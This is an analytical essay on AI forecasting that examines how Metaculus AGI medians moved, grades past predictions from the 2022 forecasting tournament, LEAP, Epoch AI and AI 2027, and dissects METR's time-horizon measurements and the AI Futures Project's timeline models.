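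A single system has to pass all four tests. For the weaker question, it must also be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, a requirement meant to exclude four specialised programs bundled together. The developers can demonstrate the system or state credibly that it would pass. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses will vote.

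For the SAT test, a model's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers now train models on huge collections of web text that probably contain far more, so a model could answer every question correctly and still not qualify. The Loebner competition last took place in 2019, but the question only requires a test of the same type.

Forecasters don't seem to expect the video game to delay resolution for long, although it looks like the hardest of the four tests for a language model. In May 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which allows less than 30 minutes of learning, was January 2026. That was more than a year before the median date for the weaker AGI question at about that time, although only 61 people had forecast. The last requirement to be met may instead be the demonstration itself, because a company gains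 little by building a system with restricted training data and running it on four old tests.

For the stronger question, the robot test will probably be the last one passed. The other three tests need only software, while assembling the model Ferrari also requires dexterous hands. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that covers AI, summarises a blog post that found AI closest to passing the language tests and furthest behind on robotics and coding. A system that answered every question in the exam collection correctly could still fail if more than a quarter of the official answers in one subject were wrong.

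Another Metaculus question supports the view that the stronger date tracks something other than general capability. Forecasters estimate how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and their median in October 2026 was 28.1. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI, September 2027, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first "general AI system". A year earlier, the same calculation put superintelligence almost three years before general AI. Medians from different questions don't strictly add up, and only 357 people answered this one. Still, the dates make more sense if forecasters expect superintelligent AI to arrive before a robot can assemble a model car.

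### How the dates moved

| Date of the figures | Weakly general AI | General AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The biggest change came earlier. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the community median for the weaker question was 2050 in early 2020 and later October 2042, then moved to January 2026 within about a year.

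Between August 2025 and July 2026, the weaker date moved 16 months later while only 11 months passed, so weak AGI appeared to be receding. Over the next three months, the weaker date moved almost a year earlier and the stronger date about two years earlier. A tracker that compared only October 2025 with October 2026 would have shown the weaker date moving by six weeks, without the swing in between.

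### Why a date can move later while AI improves

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If a forecaster learns nothing in a year except that the event hasn't happened yet, she should remove that year's probability from her forecast and scale up the rest to total 100%.

| Year of arrival | Forecast in January 2025 | A year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | – | – |
| 2026 | 15% | 17.6% | – |
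| 2027 | 15% | 17.6% | 21.4% |
| 2028 | 10% | 11.8% | 14.3% |
| 2029 | 10% | 11.8% | 14.3% |
| 2030 | 10% | 11.8% | 14.3% |
| 2031 or later | 25% | 29.4% | 35.7% |
| **Median** | mid-2028 | spring 2029 | end of 2029 |

Her median moves nine months later each year, even though the relative probabilities of the remaining years stay the same. In general, if a fraction *F* of the original probability was on dates that have passed, the new median is the date at which the original cumulative probability reaches (1 + *F*)/2. The more probability someone puts on the next few years, the faster the median moves later if the event doesn't happen.

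We can roughly apply this to the weaker question. In July 2025, its curve reached 25% in late December 2025, 50% in May 2027 and 75% in May 2030. If we draw straight lines between those points, about 36% of the probability had passed by 26 July 2026. The new median should then be where the old curve reached 68%, halfway through the remaining probability, which is around the middle of 2029. The published median was August 2028, about ten months earlier. Forecasters may therefore have become more optimistic about the remaining years, even though their date moved later.

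However, the calculation assumes that everyone removes probability from dates that have passed, and many may not. As of 26 October 2026, the weaker question's curve reached 25% at 23 September, so more than a quarter of its probability was on past dates. Some of this could be deliberate, because the question resolves to the date a qualifying system was first publicly described, even if the ruling comes later, and forecasters may think such a system already exists. But removing that quarter moves the median from September 2027 to about October 2028.

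A change in who forecasts can have a similarly large effect. Suppose 1,700 standing forecasts give a 60% chance of weak AGI by 2028, and 100 newcomers give 20%. Because the newcomers have 70% of the weight, the combined chance falls to about 32%, even though nobody has changed their mind. The crowd also isn't always serious. Users can suggest factors that would affect the date and vote on them. On 30 October 2025, a joke about an AI studying art in Vienna had 22 votes, while published tests of long agent tasks had one. People who vote for jokes may still forecast carefully.

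The criteria can also keep the date late while AI improves. Once forecasters are confident that a system can pass three of the four tests, the date depends almost entirely on news about the fourth. A year of rapid progress in mathematics and programming but little in robotics could leave the date for the stronger question unchanged, or move it later as time passes.

The shift to earlier dates in autumn 2026 is easier to interpret. The stronger date moved about two years earlier in three months, and time passing without a resolution can't explain this because it can only move a median later. Either forecasters revised their views or people with different views joined, but the published median isn't enough to tell which.

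### Joining surveys and platforms into one line

A contributed article in TechBullion (2026) puts the "median expert estimate" for AGI six years earlier at 2060 to 2070 and continues, "As of early 2026, that number has collapsed to 2033." The 2033 figure comes from Metaculus, whose forecasters are volunteers and need not be experts, but the article concludes that "the expert community" is updating faster than ever. It also gives a 2020 Metaculus figure of about 2070, which would at least allow a comparison within one platform, but it doesn't specify which Metaculus question that figure comes from.

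Joining forecasts in this way can produce a chart that shows one steady fall from 2060 to 2030. The line would start with the HLMI dates from the AI Impacts surveys, which were 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. It would continue with the dates from Metaculus's stronger question, which were June 2033 in October 2025 and November 2030 a year later.

Nine years of that fall occur at the join, between December 2024 and October 2025. But two copies of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), stored on the same day in February 2025, show medians of April 2030 and July 2032. At least one copy must have been out of date, but both medians are earlier than June 2033, so the platform's own date apparently moved later during most of the period in which the chart shows that nine-year fall.

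The join also changes what people are forecasting and how their forecasts are combined. HLMI covers every task and includes a cost condition, while the platform's system has to pass only four tests and can cost any amount. The survey weights researchers equally within each version of the question, while the platform gives recent forecasts most of the weight. If the join had used the weaker question, the drop would have been about 14 years.

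TechBullion gives 2040 for the 2023 researcher survey. That date matches the result from one of the survey's two ways of asking about HLMI, but the published combined date is 2047. Even the 2040 date is seven years from the platform's. The two groups were answering different questions, so their forecasts belong on separate lines in a chart.

### The case for the platform

Metaculus publishes the full distribution behind each median, and readers can see the criteria and argue about them in the comments. Each of the two AGI questions has more than 650 comments. Forecasters can respond to news within hours, whereas readers of the AI Impacts surveys have to wait for the next round. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* also cites the platform's scoring of forecasters.

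Many questions resolve soon enough for those scores to matter. The October 2026 list includes a median forecast of 96.5% for the highest score on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning benchmark before 2027, which anyone can check within months. For questions that resolved in 2021, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.108, far better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Metaculus also reviewed its forecasts on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and judged the forecasts useful but imperfect.

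The community's record on AI questions is weaker than its overall record. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* found a Brier score of 0.210 for the community on AI questions, compared with 0.127 on all questions. AI questions may be harder, and the data are fairly old, but 0.210 is only a modest improvement on the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always guessing 50%. Nobody has yet received a score for either AGI question, and Metaculus may have to annul them if it decides that the old tests no longer work and can't find suitable replacements.

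## Forecasts checked against what happened

It is too early to check forecasts for 2050, but many of the people who gave dates for AGI or probabilities of catastrophe also made forecasts about the next few years, and some of those outcomes are now known. The best-documented set of these forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest in which superforecasters and specialists differed by roughly a factor of ten on the extinction risk from AI.

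### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters and half were experts in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone and then joined an online group of fellow superforecasters or fellow experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and submitted new forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views.

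By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
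| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters gave the four outcomes a 9.7% chance and experts gave them a 24.6% chance. If the experts had been well calibrated, about one in four such outcomes would have happened, but all four did. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the experts had expected the olympiad gold in 2030.

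Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant, while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favours both rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

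Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The experts predicted more progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect general optimism about technology, as well as knowledge of the subject.

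### Two LEAP forecasts, overtaken or nearly so

In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a collection of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, which the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030.

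However, the problems on this benchmark change. GPT-5.2's score was for the set from the third quarter of 2025, and models may do worse on later sets. The question will still resolve to at least 33%, because only the best score counts. A reader wrote in a comment under the institute's post that the third-quarter set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the four previous leaders had solved one each.

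With only 15 problems, each is worth almost seven percentage points, so the experts' 14% amounts to about two problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20. If several such models are tested, the chance that at least one of them does this is higher. The experts were probably too pessimistic about programming, but the difference between 14% and 33% is only three problems.

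In spring 2026, the panel also forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

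That passed the public's forecast and came close to the other two. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that more than seven months of the year remained. The experts' median could still be right, but only if the record, which had doubled during the survey, rose by no more than about a tenth in that time.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

A different group predicted benchmark results more accurately. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the research organisation Epoch AI graded 421 people's predictions of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The newsletter AI Digest had recruited most of them from its readers and through social media. Half of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2030.

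| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software issues | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
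| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Respondents overestimated progress on software issues and public concern, and underestimated revenue by nearly half. The survey gave them a starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on OpenAI's sales in August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that an up-to-date figure would have been about $6.4 billion. Many respondents were multiplying the starting figure by two or three, but even tripling $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

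The almost perfect median forecast for FrontierMath also hides some error. Before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the median was about 30% below the eventual result. Afterward, it was about 10% too high.

Respondents could also add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the security researcher Carlini asked readers of his website for 90% ranges on AI questions for 2027, and they did worse. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall within more than half of them. Carlini found the same overconfidence among people who expected AGI soon and people who didn't.

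### Todd's comparison

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself with AI progress over the previous 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic, that experts did better but still underestimated the pace, and that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd is a LEAP panelist who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has a stake in the result. But he says his own forecasts also underestimated the pace.

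| Forecast | Made by | Predicted | Outcome, according to Todd |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI-assisted share of work tasks, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
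| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026 |

Two of Todd's figures differ from the Forecasting Research Institute's, though neither difference changes the direction of the error. Todd gives 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro and the institute gives 33%, although the two numbers may refer to different problem sets. Todd also writes that most people expected a three-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026, and that AI reached it in April. METR published that result in May, and it was slightly below the medians of the experts and superforecasters.

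The mathematics forecast has the largest apparent error and the least certain outcome. OpenAI's claim concerns one of the Millennium Prize problems, and Todd acknowledges that formal validation could take several years. He adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. The 2054 date comes from the AI Impacts survey, in which wording alone can shift a date by decades. Todd calls his own estimate, a 7% chance by December 2027, "woefully off", and that estimate isn't affected by survey wording.

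His verdict on company leaders sounds kinder than his rule for correcting their forecasts. If they said something would happen in six months, he writes, you would have done well to expect it in six to 18. An event that took 18 months was only a year late, but it took three times as long as the leaders had said, which is a large error about the pace of progress.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a low benchmark score can climb. Suppose a model solves 2% of problems and the odds of success double with each new version. After six new versions, the score is 57%. Someone who saw the first rise, from 2% to about 4%, and assumed the score would keep gaining two points per version would predict 14%.

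Some things moved faster than expected, but AI's economic effects did not. Like most forecasters, Todd predicted no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he reports that there haven't been any.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

Public predictions by well-known people, by contrast, have often overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects 11 of the "loudest" claims about AI. Five had been settled by September 2026, and four of those had missed. The misses were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Dario Amodei's about AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk's about AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's about AI agents joining the workforce that year. The only hit was the prediction of an olympiad gold, which forecasters in the 2022 tournament had considered very unlikely.

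A website that collects attention-grabbing claims will include many with short deadlines, so a record of one in five doesn't show how accurate forecasts of fast progress are in general. The verdicts also depend on what the grader counts. Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The website grades him on employment, and the number of US radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That refutes his advice, but it doesn't test whether software read scans better than radiologists.

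Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion column, quotes Hinton's explanation of why his forecast about radiologists was wrong. When reading scans became cheaper, hospitals performed more of them, so they still needed radiologists. He had also based his idea of the job on one former student, who only interpreted scans and never talked to people. Knowing more about neural networks wouldn't have corrected either mistake.

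Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research doubted that the forecast had come true on time, even under the generous reading that it applied only to Anthropic. Todd's rule would have extended the deadline to September 2026.

Longer scenarios contain more predictions that we can check. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes AI progress up to superintelligence in late 2027. The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It calculated the pace of progress for each numerical prediction and put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

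The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation also fell short of the prediction, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace shown in the graph that accompanied the scenario. That graph contained an error, and the growth was 104% of the pace that the team's model should have produced.

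The overall figure depends on how the team averages. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If each prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median 84%. The team prefers to average by category because it considers computing power less informative about capabilities. This is reasonable, but it changes the dates considerably. The scenario's takeoff, from AI that fully automates coding to superintelligence, runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by the team's 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, which matches the team's calculation. Dividing by the median of 0.84 gives roughly May 2027 to July 2028.

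The grade also depends on the scenario's starting estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research, which was high and which the team later lowered. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, someone who appears to be on the team says the speed-up grew during 2025 but only reached about the level they had assumed at the start, which "arguably" makes the grade too harsh. Todd cites a later update from the project that puts the overall pace at 70–90%. He also notes that the scenario showed the course of events the forecasters thought most likely, which was earlier than their median. If so, they should have expected actual progress to be somewhat slower than the scenario.

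The essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. According to *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026), three of the essay's eight major predictions are on track, one is clearly wrong and four are undecided.

### What a grade can and can't show

Advances in language models lay behind all four AI outcomes from the 2022 tournament, so the outcomes are not independent tests. If they were, we could multiply each group's probabilities, and the superforecasters would have given the four results together a chance of about 1 in 32,000 and the experts about 1 in 500, which favours the experts by 65 to 1. If we instead treat the four as one event, to which the superforecasters gave 9.7% and the experts 24.6%, the evidence favours the experts by only 2.5 to 1. The actual strength of the evidence is somewhere in between, probably nearer the lower figure.

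Long-range forecasts also tend to look too slow when graded early, because only the milestones that arrived sooner than predicted can be graded by then. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 20 milestones a median date of 2045 and a 10% chance of arriving by 2026. About two will have arrived by 2026. Someone who grades only those two will find that both came almost 20 years early and wrongly conclude that she was far too pessimistic. The 2054 mathematics date is open to this problem, but forecasts of a score on a fixed date aren't, because they all resolve together.

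Benchmarks can change between the forecast and the result. OSWorld's organisers replaced or altered most of its tasks in a July 2025 update, and a tenth of its tasks use live data from the web. For FrontierMath, respondents to the AI Digest survey saw a starting score of about 24%, from OpenAI's own test of o3. The final result came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 had reached 18.7%. Researchers also tend to build benchmarks on which current models do badly. A score of 2% can't fall much, so there is more room for forecasts to be too low than too high.

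A simple hit rate also doesn't account for how difficult the predictions were. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That record could be excellent or poor, depending on how likely the events seemed beforehand.

### Accuracy now and beliefs about 2100

In the 2022 tournament, the people who did best on the settled questions did not share a view of the long run, so their accuracy gives us no reason to prefer one view over another. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

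Epoch AI found much the same for timelines. People who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059 (higher is better). The difference wasn't significant (*p* = 0.39).

These results are stronger evidence against a strong relationship than against a modest one. A score based on 38 questions is partly luck, which weakens any correlation with it. If only 30% of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and beliefs about risk would appear as about 0.11. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the study would probably miss one that small.

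The accuracy of people's short-term forecasts may also have little relationship to their views on when AGI will arrive, because two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades. An important difference between them is how strongly they think benchmark progress indicates progress towards AGI, so another year of accurate benchmark forecasts wouldn't settle their disagreement.

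Sarma and colleagues want tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, partly to find out which milestones predict later capabilities. The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. Somebody's opinion will again settle one of them. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists.

### Correction or warning

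The evidence supports a modest upward correction to median forecasts of benchmark scores a year or two ahead when they come from superforecasters or a broad expert panel. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament and LEAP underestimated these scores, and an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes did too. However, the same correction would have made the AI Digest forecast for SWE-bench Verified less accurate.

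Even a reliable correction can go out of date, because forecasters learn from their mistakes. Applying it to their new forecasts would then correct the same error twice. Forecasts for FrontierMath in the AI Digest survey went from too low to too high after a single announcement, and Todd says he had corrected his main errors by the end of 2025. In 2022, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did, but by spring 2026 they were more optimistic than experts about long software tasks.

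The errors haven't always been in the same direction either. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the first AI Impacts survey, from 2016, and judged the researchers' forecasts "just right" overall.

Past forecasting errors are a reason to be cautious about predicted AGI dates, but we can't tell from them how much to adjust those dates. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. By September 2026 it had reached 94%, in about a fifth of the forecast time. If LEAP's median date for AGI, 2050, were wrong by the same factor, AGI would arrive in about 2031. If progress ran at 65% of the forecast pace, as it did for *AI 2027*, the date would be 2063. Neither factor comes from a forecast of AGI, and the graded forecasts give us no basis for choosing between them.

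## Expert estimates inside calculated figures: METR's time horizon and the AI Futures dates

LEAP panelists' forecasts of METR's time horizon will be checked against a figure that METR calculates. METR runs AI models on a set of tasks, counts how often they succeed and fits a curve. But the result also depends on how long each task would take a person, and for most of the longest tasks METR has only an estimate. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, puts the horizon and several estimates of its own into a computer model that calculates when AI will take over programming. Some of the numbers that most affect the resulting dates are therefore people's estimates.

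### From successes to a horizon

METR's 228 tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from about a second to more than 20 hours of human work. An AI model typically attempts each one six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that the analysts fit to the results, which we can write as

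*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. The number β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Software finds the *h* and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of roughly 0.6. On a four-hour task, the curve implies a 66% chance of success. The 12 hours measure the difficulty of the task, not how long the model can work alone, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

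METR fits a single curve to very short and very long tasks together, so better results on short tasks can lower the estimated 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper, which also nearly doubled the 80% horizon.

### Task lengths that nobody timed

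For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to do the work and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is four hours. When nobody had tried a task or nobody had succeeded, a researcher estimated the time, sometimes after consulting an expert. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times in January 2026, and the rest had estimates.

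Even a timed task involves some judgement. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) mentions that ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer, that counting failed attempts would also lengthen them, and that engineers at the top AI companies would probably be faster than the people METR hired.

To measure the errors, METR compared different people's times on the same task, and compared estimates with measured times where it had both. About 80% of single timings were within a factor of three of the true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours might therefore easily take two hours or 32. Timing more people reduces the error. Under METR's error model, the geometric mean of four successful attempts will usually be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length.

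The factor of four comes from tasks with both an estimate and a successful timing. At most five of the 31 long tasks can be among them, so we know least about the size of the error for long tasks, where METR relies most on estimates.

These errors tend to make the longest estimates too high. Suppose ten tasks all take six hours, and a researcher's estimates range from two to 20 hours. The tasks with the longest estimates will all be overestimated. For the same reason, METR expects that most of its longest tasks are shorter than listed, which would make the best models' 50% horizons too high.

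METR tried to correct for this by adding more random errors to the task lengths, seeing how much the horizon rose, and assuming that removing the original errors would lower it by the same factor. For Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The result is very uncertain, because adding the errors sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. METR can't rule out any correction from zero to 60% for the leading models. A cruder check, which capped task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

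METR's published confidence intervals don't account for errors in the human times listed for its tasks. METR computes the intervals with the bootstrap, redrawing the tasks and the model's attempts but keeping those times fixed. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. That interval is wide because METR has few long tasks, and it would be just as wide if someone had timed each of them perfectly.

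METR has more confidence in the trend. If every task were really half as long as listed, every horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. Random errors also matter little, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that an error affecting only long tasks would be more serious. For example, if horizons appear to rise from one hour to eight in a year, they appear to double every four months. If the long tasks really take half as long as estimated, the rise is from one hour to four, and the doubling time is six months.

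Changing the tasks has already changed the trend. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the human times for 26 others. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models METR used for the two trends also differed somewhat. The new figure is within the old confidence interval, and METR considers the new set of tasks better. But a month's difference in the doubling time substantially changes a projection several years ahead.

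### From a horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "automated coder" will exist. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait is

months to go = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon).

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. With 2,000 working hours in a year, a three-year horizon is 6,000 hours, or 500 times a 12-hour horizon. That takes about nine doublings, so at four months each the automated coder is about 36 months away. If a one-year horizon is enough, it is about 30 months away.

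Someone has to decide what the required horizon is, because no automated coder exists to measure and METR has no task longer than 30 hours. It is also unclear what a three-year horizon would mean. METR notes that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that last for months require people to work together.

The table shows the wait in months for different choices of these inputs.

| Required horizon | 12 hours now, doubling every 4 months | 12 hours now, every 5.5 months | 12 hours now, every 7 months | 70 minutes now, every 4 months |
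|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30 | 41 | 52 | 43 |
| 3 years | 36 | 49 | 63 | 49 |
| 10 years | 43 | 59 | 75 | 56 |

The last column is there because the AI Futures Project sets its requirement for the 80% horizon, while the 12-hour figure is a 50% horizon. The matching starting point for Opus 4.6 is its 80% horizon, about 70 minutes. Comparing a 50% horizon with an 80% requirement puts the automated coder's arrival 13 months too early.

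The project's full model also links the horizon to the computing power and algorithms behind an AI model, allows AI to speed up AI research, and lets each doubling become easier or harder than the one before. The simple formula shows how the inputs affect the result, but it can't reproduce the project's dates. The change in difficulty between doublings can affect the date more than everything in the table. METR says that the setting for this change can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for choosing it.

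### Why the date moved in April 2026

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median estimate for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), was that he had cut the required 80% time horizon from three years to one "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6".

In the simple formula, cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half, so the cut probably explains only part of the change. The project also switched to METR's new set of tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, which removes 13 months in the formula even with the old three-year requirement. Smaller changes included a higher estimate of how much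 AI already helps programmers.

Eli Lifland's forecast supports this reading. His median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, a slightly larger shift than Kokotajlo's. The update lists no change to his requirement, but he shortened his doubling time to 4.5 months.

The doubling time is closer to a measurement than the requirement is, because METR publishes a trend. But METR's figure was 89 days (about three months) since 2024 and more than six months since 2019, so Kokotajlo and Lifland had to judge how much of the recent speed would last.

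Opus 4.6 influenced the date in two ways: its long horizon went into the data, and it impressed one forecaster, who lowered the horizon required to replace programmers. Lowering the requirement can be legitimate, since a shorter horizon may be enough if a model with a 12-hour horizon turns out to be more useful than expected. But a reader who sees the date move by 18 months can't tell how much of the shift came from test results and how much from the forecaster's impression of one model.

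### titotal's critique and the reply

The model that originally accompanied *AI 2027* forecast a similar milestone, the "superhuman coder". titotal, a computational physicist, went through its code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). His central objection concerned a curve to which the forecasters had given a probability of about 40%. On this curve, the first doubling of the horizon takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. An endless series of such doublings takes

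4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. The simulation still gave a median date of 2035 for the superhuman coder and a most common date in 2026.

titotal also found that the code used exactly 15 minutes and exactly 10% in every run, with no allowance for either being wrong. Another part of the model appeared to rest on results from the RE-Bench benchmark. The write-up showed a curve fitted to those results, which put the date when AI would match the best human score between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation didn't use that curve. It used ranges that the forecasters had entered themselves, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

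Past data couldn't show which curve was right. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's results, and both fitted closely. One predicted an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves that someone could plausibly defend, and their dates for superhuman coders ranged from within a year to never.

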